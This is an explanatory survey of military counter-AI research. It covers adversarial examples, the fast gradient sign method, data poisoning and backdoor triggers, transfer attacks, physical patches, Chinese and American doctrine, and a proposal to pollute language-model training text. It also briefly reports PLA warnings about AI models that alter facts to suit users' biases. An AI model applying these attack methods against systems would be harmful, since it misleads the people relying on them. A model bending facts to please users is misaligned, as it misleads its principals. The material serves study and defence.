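# Counter-AI warfare: military research on deceiving an adversary's machine-learning systems

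## What counter-AI is and how a machine-learning system is deceived

Counter-AI means degrading, deceiving or exploiting an opponent's artificial-intelligence systems. Its usual target is machine learning, software that learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Armed forces use such software to find vehicles in drone video, read radar and satellite images, and sort reports for commanders. Computer-vision programs had already helped to detect people and objects of interest in Iraq and Syria when *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Alhajjar, 2022) warned NATO planners about the subject. An opponent who can make such a program miss a missile launcher, or report one in an empty field, misleads the people who rely on it.

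The terminology is not settled. In *Evaluating the Resiliency of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, a briefing from the US Army Cyber Institute, Bastian (2022) uses "adversarial AI" for mathematical methods that degrade, deny, deceive or manipulate an AI system, and reserves "counter-AI" for defending and testing American systems. University researchers mostly say "adversarial machine learning". Counter-AI can mean either attacking an adversary's systems or defending one's own. Both senses cover much the same techniques, because a red team, which attacks its own side's systems to find weaknesses, has to do what an enemy would do.

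Strom (2021), in *Negative, suppression is VOID*, a master's thesis at the US Marine Corps Command and Staff College, explains why an officer might want the attacking kind of counter-AI. Suppressing fire works because the people under it are afraid. An autonomous weapon has no fear, so gunfire affects it only by damaging it. Strom concludes that the United States should invest in deceiving the learning algorithms inside such weapons. One student's thesis is not evidence of what the Marine Corps does, but its reasoning can be judged on its merits.

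Models that different developers build for the same task often share weaknesses, so a trick that works on an enemy's model may also work on one's own. A state that discovers such a trick can repair its systems and warn its suppliers, or keep the trick secret so the enemy stays exposed. The US government has a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), for making this choice about ordinary software flaws.

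### Jamming, hacking and camouflage

Jamming disrupts the signal by drowning a receiver in noise, and wartime chaff filled radar screens with false echoes. Both work whether a person or a program interprets the result. In a typical counter-AI attack, the sensor works properly and delivers an accurate picture, but the model misinterprets it. An attack can be both electronic warfare and counter-AI if it transmits a signal crafted to make a learned radar classifier choose the wrong label.

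*Hacking AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that some attacks on machine learning require little or no access to the victim's network. An attacker may therefore not need the software flaw or stolen password that a hacker uses to get into a computer. The paper also warns that developers often cannot patch the weaknesses these attacks exploit as they would patch ordinary software. The weaknesses lie in what the model learned, so there is no faulty line of code to correct. Developers can retrain the model on attacked examples with their correct labels, a method called adversarial training. This usually reduces accuracy somewhat on unaltered inputs, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

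Counter-AI still overlaps with hacking. An intruder who breaks into a server and replaces the model file doesn't need subtler methods, and *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) makes the general point that ordinary cyberattackers can achieve the same objectives. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the surrounding platform to older cybersecurity taxonomies, while the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) also counts the exploitation of hardware, workflows and supply chains as adversarial machine learning.

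Counter-AI has the same purpose as camouflage, but according to Bastian it differs in that the newer countermeasures are engineered specifically to defeat AI. Such a pattern may look garish to a person and still hide a vehicle from a model, while a net that hides the vehicle from people will often hide it from the model too. Ordinary disguise can therefore deceive a model without any mathematics. Vassilev and colleagues include among their real-world cases a New Jersey man who, according to federal prosecutors, got fake driving licences past a face-recognition service by wearing wigs.

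### From the sensor to the decision

Bastian describes a military AI system as a chain. Sensors and other sources supply data, which a conditioning stage filters and organises. An algorithm then turns the data into labels, alerts or estimates. People work with that output, and a mission depends on what they decide. With drone video, for example, the camera produces frames, software resizes them, a model draws boxes around vehicles, an analyst checks the boxes and a commander acts.

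The model in a machine-learning system is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. In supervised learning, the most common form of training, developers supply examples with the correct answers, such as thousands of pictures labelled "truck" or "tank". A loss function measures how wrong the model's output is on each example, and the training algorithm gradually adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. Once the model is deployed, the weights normally stay fixed while it processes new, unlabelled inputs. "Deceiving" a model is a figure of speech, because a model has no beliefs. It turns input numbers into output numbers, and an attack succeeds when the output suits the attacker.

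Two kinds of vision model matter most here. A classifier gives one label to a whole image, usually by computing a score for each possible label and taking the highest. An object detector locates and labels the objects in an image. It proposes many boxes, each with a label and a confidence score, and the software discards those that score below a threshold. Vassilev and colleagues point out that detectors are harder to attack than classifiers, because the attacker has to defeat several overlapping boxes of different sizes at once.

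A detector can miss something that is there (a false negative) or report something that is not (a false positive). Alhajjar gives the examples of a system that labels an enemy fighter jet as a bird and an autonomous weapon that labels friendly combat vehicles as enemy ones. Accepting a decoy as real is also a false positive. An attacker can exploit any change to the detection threshold, because an operator who lowers it to catch more hidden targets will also let in more decoys, and raising it to reject decoys makes hiding easier.

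Alhajjar recommends keeping people in the loop because they can recognise an attack and correct the system. This argument is more persuasive for false positives than for missed targets. After a false alarm, an analyst can look at the image and see that the tank is plywood. If the system misses a target, it gives the analyst no image to check, so nobody has reason to object unless somebody is also watching the raw video. Human review also affects whether an attack succeeds. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) criticises research on adversarial machine learning for focusing too much on the model and counting an attack as a success once a classification changes. A changed label is a military success only if it gets past the other sensors and the analyst and changes what the commander does.

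### Where the attacks enter

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the stage at which they happen, by the attacker's goal, and by what the attacker controls and knows. The goals come from computer security. An attack on availability makes the system useless or slow, an attack on integrity makes it produce the wrong outputs, and an attack on privacy extracts information from it. For military purposes, evasion, poisoning and extraction cover most of the taxonomy, and each enters the chain at a different point.

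In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input to a finished model, either at the sensor or between the sensor and the model, and leaves the model itself alone. An input deliberately changed to make the model give a wrong output is called an adversarial example. The attack is untargeted if any wrong output will do, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one, such as "civilian bus".

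Data poisoning means planting false or crafted data that a model will learn from or later consult. Crude poisoning lowers the model's overall accuracy, which its owner is likely to notice in testing. Targeted poisoning spoils the answer for a few chosen inputs and leaves the rest intact. A backdoor makes the model fail only when an input contains a feature the attacker has chosen. Suppose an attacker slips pictures of military trucks with a certain roof marking into the training set, labeled "civilian". The trained model performs normally in every test that lacks the marking, but fails when the attacker's own trucks carry it. The attacker must control both some of the training data and the later input, and Vassilev and colleagues know of no other class of attack with that requirement. In a "clean-label" attack, the poisoner supplies altered pictures and the victim's own staff attach the correct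 labels. A supplier of ready-made models could tamper with the weights instead of the data.

One of Bastian's cases suggests that an adversary may not need a spy among a military model's developers to poison it. A program that detects intrusions in network traffic learns what normal traffic looks like from recorded traffic. An adversary who mixes odd variations into everyday activity during the recording can widen the range of traffic the model classifies as normal until it includes a later attack. The same could hold wherever one side trains a model on its observations of the other, because the observed side can poison the data by behaving strangely in view of the sensor.

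In an extraction attack, the attacker sends a model many inputs, records the outputs, and uses the pairs to train a copy. This alone does not cause the original model to make errors, but it gives the attacker a copy on which to practise other attacks. An enemy cannot ordinarily query a targeting system the way a paying customer can query a commercial service, so extraction in war depends on some unusual access. Bastian gives the example of capturing a hardened device that contains the model.

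Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) classifies attacks differently. According to Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems*, its scheme has seven classes. Two of them, characterisation and inversion, are ways of learning about a model or its data, and so are closest to extraction. Two cover training, one for poisoned data and the other for a malicious training process. Two cover tampering, one with the model's inputs, which corresponds to evasion, and the other with the model's own files. The seventh covers hardware, which has no class of its own in the American taxonomy. The NCSC also matches the classes to eight goals, including reconnaissance, evading detection, embedding hidden behaviour and wasting the victim's resources. Decoys serve that last goal as much as they cause misclassification.

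### The fast gradient sign method

Researchers knew by 2004 that small edits could get junk mail past simple learned filters. In 2013 two groups, led by Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio, independently found a general recipe: treat the search for a deceptive input as an optimisation problem and let the model's own mathematics solve it. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues then reduced the recipe to a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

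x' = x + ε·sign(∇x L)

Here x is the original input as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, and x' is the adversarial example. L is the loss, the same measure of error that the developers used in training, computed for the correct label. ∇x L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. It has one number per pixel, measuring how fast the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. The sign function replaces each number with +1 (brighten the pixel), −1 (darken it) or 0 (where the pixel makes no difference). The attacker chooses ε, a small number that sets how much each pixel changes. Unlike training, which adjusts the weights to lower the loss on fixed examples, the attack leaves the weights fixed and adjusts the input to raise the loss. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the desired label and subtracts the step instead of adding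 it.

An almost invisible change to an image can have a large effect because many tiny changes to a model's inputs add up. Suppose a linear model has 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of +0.1 or −0.1. It multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the results, and reports a vehicle when the total is above zero. An image scores 0.6, and the attacker may change each input by no more than 0.01. Raising an input with a negative weight by that amount, or lowering one with a positive weight, reduces the score by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Doing this to all 1,000 inputs reduces the score by 1.0, to −0.4, so the model no longer reports a vehicle.

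Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. If each input moves up or down by 0.01 at random, about half of the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The typical net change grows only with the square root of the number of inputs. Here it is √1,000 × 0.001, or about 0.03, so the image would still score near 0.6. The gap between aligned and random changes widens as the number of inputs grows. With 100,000 inputs and weights of the same magnitude, the aligned change shifts the score by 100 and the random one by about 0.3. Good performance on noisy or blurred pictures is therefore poor evidence that a model will withstand an attacker, who chooses the most damaging change rather than a random one.

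Real networks are not linear, so the gradient is reliable only close to the original image, and one large step can overshoot. Later methods take many small steps instead. Projected gradient descent, for example, recomputes the gradient after each step and, if the total change exceeds a set limit, brings the image back within it. Other researchers found universal perturbations, single patterns that cause errors when added to most images. These are useful to an attacker who cannot know in advance what picture the enemy's camera will take.

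### What the attacker knows

An attacker needs the model to compute ∇x L exactly. An attack made with full knowledge of the model is called a white-box attack. Vassilev and colleagues describe full knowledge as a very strong assumption, but justify it as a way to test a system against the worst possible adversary. The assumption is sometimes plausible. Bastian notes that an enemy might work out which open-source components a developer used, or steal the code.

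In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's inner workings. Authors differ over what other access the term allows. Vassilev and colleagues describe a black-box attacker who can often still query the model and read its answers. By repeatedly changing the input slightly and seeing how the score changes, the attacker can estimate the gradient. If the model returns only a label, the attacker can search along the boundary where one label changes to another. Recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Bastian uses a separate term, "hidden box", for an attacker who cannot query the model either and can only guess how its owner built it. This is the usual situation in war, but there is little about it in the literature on queries.

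A hidden-box attack is conceivable because of transfer, in which an attack built on one model also succeeds against a different model. The attacker trains a substitute, uses full knowledge of it to make adversarial examples, and hopes that they work on the real target, as they often do. One explanation is that models trained for the same task learn similar boundaries between categories. Vassilev and colleagues cite research finding that success depends mainly on the target's inherent vulnerability and the substitute's complexity.

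Bastian's briefing includes a test of a transfer attack on face recognition. A ResNet50 network served as the deployed system, and a DenseNet121 network served as the attacker's substitute. The two were trained on separate parts of one public collection of faces. The testers used the fast gradient sign method to alter images against the substitute, fed those images to the deployed network, and measured its performance over 100,000 pairs of images. The attacks did substantial damage even though the networks differed in design and training images. But the test conditions favored the attacker, because both networks learned the same task from the same collection and the altered images went directly into the target as files. An army guessing at a foreign system would not know its training data or exact task, and Bastian writes that transfer attacks harm the deployed system "in some cases".

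### From image files to physical objects

Most of these attacks assume that the attacker can set the value of every pixel, but someone hiding a real vehicle can alter only the vehicle itself, with paint, tape or print. The alteration must then pass through air, lens, sensor and image compression before it reaches the model. The change of 0.01 in the example above, where inputs run from 0 to 1, is fewer than three levels on an ordinary 256-level brightness scale, too small for a printer or camera to preserve reliably. The attacker also does not know the distance, angle or lighting of the camera's view.

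Physical attackers therefore tend to give up invisibility and make a strong change confined to one area. An adversarial patch, for example, is a printed or painted pattern designed to mislead a vision model that has it in view. Vassilev and colleagues describe printed spectacle frames that let the wearer escape a face-recognition system or pass for someone else, and black and white stickers that caused a classifier to misread road signs. To make a pattern work outdoors, designers use a technique called expectation over transformation. They simulate many angles, distances and lighting conditions, and optimise the pattern for its average effect over all of them. The resulting pattern works more reliably across conditions but is usually weaker in any one of them. Its performance also depends on how well the simulation matches real conditions. There is no reason to expect a pattern tuned for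 daylight cameras to work on an infrared sensor, or on synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which uses a moving sensor to build an image by day or night and through cloud.

### Laboratory, battlefield and secrecy

Armed forces keep most results against real military systems secret, because publishing a success would tell the victim what to repair. The public evidence comes mostly from laboratories, where the experimenters choose the model, the images and the permitted change. Such work can establish that a weakness exists and measure it under stated conditions, but it cannot show how likely an attack is to succeed against an unknown system with several sensors and an analyst. Reports from the field describe real conditions, but the cause of a failure is doubtful. RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems*, a study for the British foreign ministry, lists among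 its findings the difficulty of telling a deliberate attack from an ordinary malfunction of a fragile model. Real attackers also do not necessarily use the methods that laboratories study. In a civilian case that Vassilev and colleagues recount, researchers went through 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain, and identified 100 adversarial examples. The fraudsters had cropped, masked or blurred the pictures without computing any gradients.

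## What armed forces say they want: doctrine and programme papers

Armed forces keep their test results secret, so much of the public evidence about counter-AI consists of what soldiers and officials write about it. Their papers differ in authority. A national strategy commits a government, and an invitation to bid for a contract commits at least some money. An officer's article in a military journal commits only its author, and an outside columnist has no say in what an army buys. Even the most authoritative paper records only an intention and cannot show that a capability exists, works or has been used. An invitation to bid suggests, if anything, that the buyer does not yet have what it is asking for.

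### China: official policy and newspaper theory

China's declared policy is to adopt AI throughout its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). China calls this "intelligentization", which CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* defines broadly as the use of AI and other advanced technologies for defence. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, has called it a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors. A RAND study (2026), based on PLA publications and statements up to mid-2025, describes the policy as a top priority of Xi Jinping and links it to the PLA's aim of matching or surpassing the American military by mid-century.

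The idea of attacking an enemy's AI appears in a less authoritative source, the theory pages of the armed forces' newspaper, PLA Daily. Its editors are unlikely to print a proposal that the leadership rejects, but contributors' articles are not orders.

PLA Daily carried articles on the subject years before the recent attention to it. In PLA Daily (2020), a contributor listing the risks of military AI wrote that breaking into and sabotaging an opponent's systems is normal in war, and that algorithms built on big data remain fragile against poisoned data. An article on false data in PLA Daily (2021) used the Allied deception before the Normandy landings as its example. By the contributor's account, the Allies sent two reconnaissance aircraft over Calais for every one over Normandy, with the same ratio for targets bombed and tons of bombs dropped. A German officer who inferred the landing place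 from those counts would have chosen Calais, and so would a program that had learned to predict attacks from air activity. The contributor expected deception with data to spread from people to machines, in peacetime as well as in war, and advised the PLA to collect data from many sources and verify it repeatedly.

Singer and Graham (2025), writing as outside analysts, give a detailed English account of the present concept in Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive*. They attribute the concept to an article that PLA Daily published in May 2025 in a series on intelligentized warfare. The original is probably "Focusing on Counter-AI Operations in Intelligentized Warfare", by Kang Ruizhi and Li Shengjie, which appeared on page 7 on 20 May. Morris, Gao and Wei (2025) list it with its Chinese title in *PLA Watch #5*, a newsletter of the Asia Society's Center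 for China Analysis. The month, newspaper and subject match, and the date also fits a notice from the think tank Defense Priorities, *How China’s military might use anti-AI tactics on the battlefields of the future* (2025), which is dated 21 May. The identification is not certain, because Morris, Gao and Wei treat the article as one of seven pieces about military data.

The two English accounts also differ in emphasis. According to Morris and colleagues, Kang and Li expect adversaries such as the United States to rely heavily on AI, so they want the PLA to anticipate and disrupt those adversaries' algorithms and decision loops. The division into three targets comes from Defense One.

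### Data, algorithms and computing power

An AI system needs data, an algorithm to process it, and computers to run the algorithm. According to Defense One, the Chinese concept includes a form of attack on each, and PLA Daily recommended attacking all three at once. One plausible reason is that the defences depend on each other. An operator who suspects false data will want to check it against other sensors, which takes computing power. If the computers are already overloaded, the check comes late or not at all.

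"Counter-data" operations cover two kinds of attack that Western taxonomies treat separately. The first is evasion, such as using coatings and emitters to give a vehicle the radar, heat, visual and even engine-vibration signature of another type. The second is poisoning, which means inserting corrupted examples into an opponent's data. The distinction matters for judging the concept because an army can alter its own vehicles at any time but cannot choose what data a foreign defence ministry uses for training.

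"Counter-algorithm" operations use crafted inputs and logical tricks to exploit weak points in a model. They are also supposed to break its "reward" signals, so that it wastes time on fruitless searches. The word "reward" suggests reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and receives a number that scores each result. An enemy can corrupt the reward only while the program is learning. After that, the enemy has to create situations in which habits that were rewarded in training no longer work. For example, if a search program has learned to return to places where it once found vehicles, the enemy could keep it busy with a few abandoned ones.

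Attacks on computing power can be "hard", meaning missiles or cyberattacks against data centres and communications links, or "soft", meaning a flood of electromagnetic noise that ties up processors. Hard attacks require no knowledge of machine learning, but they carry the escalation risks of any strike. If a command system can examine 50 radar tracks a second and 20 real vehicles are in view, it checks each one every 0.4 seconds. If a soft attack adds 480 false tracks, the system checks each one only every ten seconds, and a lorry travelling at 54 kilometres an hour moves 150 metres between checks. The false signals must be good enough to get past simple filters, because noise that the receiver discards at once takes almost no processing.

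Other Chinese writers use overlapping lists. In a 2024 study, also described by Defense One, PLA researchers count data pollution, "reversal", backdoors and adversarial attacks as soft-kill techniques, a broader definition than the newspaper's. Most of these terms are familiar from civilian research. Using them shows that the researchers follow that work, but not that they can plant a backdoor in an American targeting model.

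PLA commentators also describe joint operations as a contest between algorithms. They advise planners to test how enemy algorithms make decisions, scramble the signals that guide drone swarms, and manoeuvre outside the patterns those systems favour. Testing is difficult when an army cannot query the model. In peacetime it might fly an aircraft towards a radar and watch the response, but that response reflects both the model's output and the decisions of everyone who handled it. Pei and Shi (2026), of the PLA's National Defence University, expect "algorithm confrontation" to become more prominent during 2026. Their article, published in a science newspaper, is a forecast about drone warfare and does not announce a programme.

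Chinese companies sell products that would suit the concept. Huaqin Technology offers camouflage that works against radar, infrared and visual sensors, JX Gauss makes full-size inflatable radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts, and Chengdu M&S Electronics lists equipment that generates false radar targets. Armies bought decoys and radar reflectors long before anyone used machine learning to look for tanks, so these catalogues are weak evidence of interest in AI. RealAI's RealSafe is more specific to AI, because it automatically builds test cases designed to fool a model. RealAI sells it as a defensive tool, but an attacker could use the test cases just as well, at least against models similar to those RealSafe was built to examine.

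### Exercises, and officers who must overrule their machines

A Defense One article opens with an exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert. Blue Force bombarded decoys that it mistook for Red Force's artillery. The Red commander had set out dummy guns and what he called "professional stand-ins", which reproduced the signatures of units and troops. By firing, Blue gave away its own positions, and it had lost more than half of its fire units when exercise control called a halt. The article credits the ruse with tricking Blue's sensors and its AI-assisted targeting. But a good dummy gun also deceives human observers, and Blue's losses came from an old artillery problem, since firing a gun reveals its position. Measuring how much the AI contributed to Blue's mistake would require a second run with the AI switched off.

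Other examples in the article concern detecting an enemy's deception. In August 2023 a PLA Air Force drone regiment held a drill in which its pilots had to tell real targets from fake ones. A 2024 Chinese study described a method for underwater drones to recognise acoustic decoys and ignore them while attacking a ship. Singer and Graham write that the PLA is teaching troops "to fight the model as much as the soldier". The drills fit that description loosely, and are better evidence that the PLA expects others to deceive its own sensors and operators.

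Chinese military writers discuss this exposure openly. In April 2025, according to Defense One, PLA Daily warned that commanders could become dependent on technology and amplify biases in its training data. It proposed adding deception to simulations and war games so that officers practise recognising and overriding bad advice. Later commentary called for "cognitive consistency" between operator and tool, with war games in which instructors can see when an officer overrules a wrong algorithm and explain why. Lieutenant General He Lei urged in 2024 that people keep control of life-and-death decisions, which presupposes that they are able to disagree with the machine's output.

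Training officers to be suspicious of a program can also cause errors. Suppose a program has to label 100 objects as real or decoy and gets 90 right. An officer with this training overrules it 20 times, correcting eight of its ten errors but also reversing 12 correct labels. Together they make 14 errors, four more than the program alone. An instructor who counted only the errors caught would rate this officer highly. An enemy could also exploit such training by making real targets look slightly wrong so that officers dismiss correct alerts.

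The PLA's purchasing makes the remedy harder to apply. *China's Military AI Wish List*, a CSET study of the PLA's requests for proposals, found demand for decision-support systems, which combine many sources of data to advise commanders. The PLA wants these systems partly to compensate for perceived weaknesses in its officers' judgement, yet it is asking the same officers to catch the systems' errors. Some of the requests were for systems that use open-source data to support strategic decisions. Anyone can publish such data, including the adversary whose intentions the system is meant to estimate. The study also found many requests for technology to detect American naval assets, so ships are an obvious subject for American deception.

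Reports from inside the force support the same conclusion. Morris and colleagues describe an article about a missile brigade that was trying to connect its reconnaissance, command and strike data. Its hardware and software were incompatible, its data was held in separate systems, and its commanders lacked data literacy. Some officers were overwhelmed by information, while others relied too much on automated systems. In *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*, Liu reports another PLA Daily warning, about AI models that alter facts to suit their user's biases. This fault can occur without enemy interference, but it would help an enemy whose deception confirmed what the commander already believed, because the model would reinforce that belief.

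### Taiwan and Russia

*淺談中共兵棋推演變革*, a 2026 article in an academic journal published by Taiwan's navy, discusses how the PLA's war games are changing. Its keywords include "Anti-intelligentization Interference (Counter-AI)" and asymmetric warfare. It also recommends that Taiwan build its own intelligent platforms and fit AI advice into "mission command", in which subordinates are free to decide how to carry out an order. A force that works this way passes fewer decisions through one central model, so an enemy gains less by deceiving that model. The article contributes to professional debate and does not commit the navy to anything.

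*A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025) compares recent Russian and Chinese writing about AI and military power. It covers military AI as a whole, of which counter-AI is a small part. Observers have also reported unusual paint on vehicles in Ukraine, which is more direct evidence of Russian interest in counter-AI.

### United States: a tender for decoy telephones

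In September 2026 the US Department of Defense asked industry for a device to deceive an adversary's AI, through Small Business Innovation Research, a programme that pays small firms to develop technology for the government. According to Military Times, the department wants a "digital exhaust deception system". Digital exhaust is the metadata that a mobile phone emits automatically, such as its location and identity number. An adversary with access to a foreign phone network can use this data to learn a unit's daily routine and notice interruptions, such as preparation for a mission. The adversary can also find a sensitive building from the number of phones inside or the hours when they all stop transmitting.

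The Department wants small transmitters that generate the phone signals of AI "personas", people who do not exist. Each transmitter would run at least two personas, and later four or more, weigh less than two pounds and last up to 36 hours on battery. Bidding opened on 23 September and closes on 21 October. In the first phase a firm produces a design and algorithms, in the second a prototype, and in the third finished software and decoy devices. The device for a team would be the size of a Wi-Fi router, and the device for one person would be the size of a puck.

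This is another case of evasion. If 30 soldiers each carry a phone and a device with two personas, an eavesdropper detects what look like 90 phones. But three phones that travel together all day probably belong to one person, so the solicitation requires the signals to "mimic realistic patterns of life". For instance, a persona might keep up the usual evening traffic at a barracks after the occupants have switched off their phones and left.

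At a minimum, the system must defeat basic traffic analysis. The eventual aim is to defeat behavioural tracking by advanced AI, which a bidder will find difficult to demonstrate. A small firm can test its personas against models it builds or buys, but not against the foreign intelligence service's model, so success would depend on whether personas that fool the firm's models also fool the service's. The service may also have years of records from the same phone network, and would then know better than the firm what normal traffic looks like there.

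The solicitation is stronger evidence of official interest than any of the Chinese newspaper articles, because a government department wrote it and intends to pay for the result. But its purpose is narrower than that of the PLA concept, because the Department wants to hide its own people, as armies did with false radio traffic long before AI. According to Military Times, Japan used decoy signals in 1941 to persuade American analysts that its fleet was at home while the fleet sailed for Pearl Harbor.

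### American articles and opinion

Some American writers propose attacking an enemy's AI more directly. In *From Data to Victory*, published in the military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, Grossman and Goldman (2026) argue that armed forces should seek "analytic superiority", an advantage in collecting data, building models and deploying them, while degrading or denying the adversary's ability to do the same. Their offensive strategies include infiltrating the adversary's computing infrastructure, poisoning its data and weakening its models. Emily Goldman is a cyber strategist at the National Security Agency, and Robert Grossman directs a data-science centre at the University of Chicago. The article presents their own argument, which they evidently do not regard as official policy, since they criticise the Pentagon's AI strategy memorandum of January 2026 for pursuing the most powerful models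 instead of an advantage relative to an adversary.

Grossman and Goldman's framework is similar to the Chinese one. They divide the work into infrastructure, modelling, operations and strategy, while PLA Daily divides it into data, algorithms and computing power. Anyone who lists the parts of a machine-learning system and asks how to damage each will arrive at something similar, so the resemblance need not mean that either side copied the other or has a secret capability. Including operations is useful because it covers the step at which someone uses a model's output to make a decision. Grossman and Goldman also warn that an adversary could plant exploits in American infrastructure in peacetime and activate them in a conflict.

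Grossman and Goldman describe how Ukrainian operators fly a drone by radio while it is outside the range of Russian jamming, then hand it over to an onboard vision model that follows a patch of pixels to the target. They use the example to show how better analytics can defeat jamming. It also helps explain why soldiers have become interested in attacking models, because a defender who can no longer stop the drone by jamming its radio link has a reason to try to mislead its vision model.

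The word "offensive" can be misleading in American writing on counter-AI. In an opinion article for The Cipher Brief, a former leader of digital transformation at the CIA calls for a counter-AI strategy with defensive, offensive and strategic parts, but the offensive part consists of red teams. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has also funded research on protecting and testing American models, in programmes such as GARD and SABER. Counting every American paper on "offensive" counter-AI would therefore overstate how many propose attacking an adversary's systems.

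An opinion piece in Defense News explicitly calls for a doctrine of "AI counter measures" against China. It proposes burning out the chips in drones with microwave weapons and disabling data centres by attacking their cooling pumps or power supply. It also suggests exploiting the biases of Chinese leaders, such as Xi's hurry to modernise, and studying how Chinese design teams communicate, on the theory that organisations build systems that copy their own structure. These proposals indicate where to look for weaknesses, but the piece identifies no actual flaw in a Chinese system.

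Its most specific proposal is to pollute the text that large language models learn from. The United States would give weapons ambiguous names, such as a celebrity's, and continually publish misleading material online as a kind of chaff. The author argues that this could reach even computers with no internet connection, when their owners update them from online sources. However, the examples are of keyword searches that return the wrong thing. A language model also uses the surrounding words, so a passage about runways and squadrons would make it clear that the name refers to an aircraft.

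Flooding the web with false text would have a further drawback, which chaff over Germany did not have. American and allied companies train their models on the same public web as Chinese companies, so their models would take in the false text too. To protect them, the government would have to tell developers which material to filter out. The more developers it told, the more likely China would be to find out and filter the same material.

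## Experiments on image and radar recognition

Of the attacks proposed in the Chinese and American papers, evasion is the easiest to test in public, because a test needs little more than a car, a printer and a drone. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues ran such tests for RAND. Their report, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (December 2022), concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US Department of Defense than academic research implies, because a real enemy would find them hard to design and could often get the same result by simpler means. Several teams have since reported results that bear on this conclusion.

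Zhang and colleagues imagined a near-future conflict in which the American side, "Blue", looks for a valuable enemy object using cameras, synthetic aperture radar and intercepted communications. Models process all three, software combines their detections, and analysts check its output. The enemy, "Red", tries to keep the object hidden. The study excluded hacking, so Red has to change something physical, such as paint, reflectors or its own radio transmissions. In several experiments, however, the team gave Red full knowledge of the model and let it edit the data directly, to see how well an attacker could do at best.

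### What knowledge of the model is worth

One experiment measured how much Red gains from intelligence about Blue's model. It used CIFAR-10, a public collection of about 60,000 tiny colour pictures of ten kinds of object. Blue's classifier, a small network, labelled 73% of unaltered pictures correctly. Red attacked it with the fast gradient sign method and could change every pixel. When Red lacked the weights, it trained a substitute network and relied on the attack transferring to Blue's. When Red did not know the network's layout, or architecture, it guessed the wrong one.

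| What Red knows about Blue's model | Blue's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights (white-box) | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 10% |
| Architecture only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| None of these (black-box) | 18% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that Blue should protect its weights and training data, but their results support this advice only weakly. Even the black-box attack left Blue's classifier not far above the 10% accuracy expected from random guessing among ten equally common labels. Total secrecy preserved ten percentage points of accuracy out of a possible 65. They acknowledge in a note that revealing such details gave Red only a minor advantage here.

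The experiment may also overstate how well black-box attacks work. The team suggests that CIFAR-10 is so uniform that Red's substitute may have ended up very similar to Blue's model. When they blurred Red's training pictures to imitate a different sensor, Blue's accuracy under attack rose from 18% to 20%. An army that trained its substitute on civilian cars to attack a model trained on military vehicles would face a much larger mismatch than the blur created.

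Two defences had serious drawbacks. Blue could split its training data three ways, train a model on each part, and deploy one while keeping two in reserve in case Red stole the first. But with only a third of the data each, the models were just 10–12% accurate under the same black-box attack, compared with 18% for the single model. Shuffling the pixels in a secret order made Red's attacks much less effective but cut the model's ordinary accuracy by 20%.

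Bastian's example of a captured device that contains the model is especially relevant to air forces. In *Adversarial AI Concerns in Air Warfare Platforms*, Singh (2025), a retired Indian air marshal, points out that running models on aircraft and drones saves bandwidth, but that air forces lose both in war. Singh therefore wants these systems to be able to destroy themselves.

### A Jeep under a drone

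For the outdoor trial, Zhang and colleagues drove a Jeep Wrangler around a remote property with dense foliage and open desert. A photographer filmed the Jeep with and without printed patches on it, using a drone that flew at up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). The team also laid patches on the ground along the route. They trained three object detectors on three sets of overhead images and designed the patches with full knowledge of each detector.

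When the team inserted the patches digitally into the detectors' own images, detection fell to nearly zero for all three. Outdoors, the patches interfered with detection only up to about 100 feet (30 metres), because the camera could not resolve the pattern from higher up. At 100 feet, detectors drew two boxes on the Jeep instead of one around the whole vehicle.

These outdoor results are weaker evidence than the digital ones. The study describes them and shows example frames but gives no success rate. A Jeep detected as two objects is also not hidden, since an analyst would presumably look at either box. None of the three detectors had a label for Jeeps, two had not been designed for desert conditions, and one often called the Jeep a building even without a patch. All three still located the unpatched Jeep in most frames.

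The team extrapolated from this trial to a surveillance aircraft at 25,000 feet, watching from 250 kilometres away. They wrote that Red would plausibly need patches at least as big as football fields, which would be practical only for targets that seldom move. They ruled out patches on a mobile vehicle's roof or in its camouflage paint, although observers have since reported unusual paint on vehicles in Ukraine.

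The football-field estimate seems to overstate the importance of distance. A long lens that enlarges the vehicle enlarges a patch on its roof by the same factor. If a vehicle is 50 pixels long in the image, a patch covering a third of its length is about 17 pixels long, whether the camera is 100 metres or ten kilometres away. The patch fails when the image has enough pixels for the detector to recognise the vehicle but too few to show the patch's pattern, as happened above 100 feet. The study's most practical advice is therefore to use a model that recognises vehicles at the smallest possible size, or to run several models at different scales and compare their outputs.

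### Thirty frames a second

Even a patch that nearly always works may not hide a moving vehicle from video, because the camera captures so many frames. Zhang and colleagues assume, in Red's favor, that a patch succeeds in 99% of frames. At 30 frames a second, the detector still finds the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on average, which they consider enough for a clever algorithm to track it. The chance of the patch hiding the vehicle for ten seconds, or 300 frames in a row, is 0.99³⁰⁰, about 5%. For an even chance, the patch would need to succeed in 99.77% of frames.

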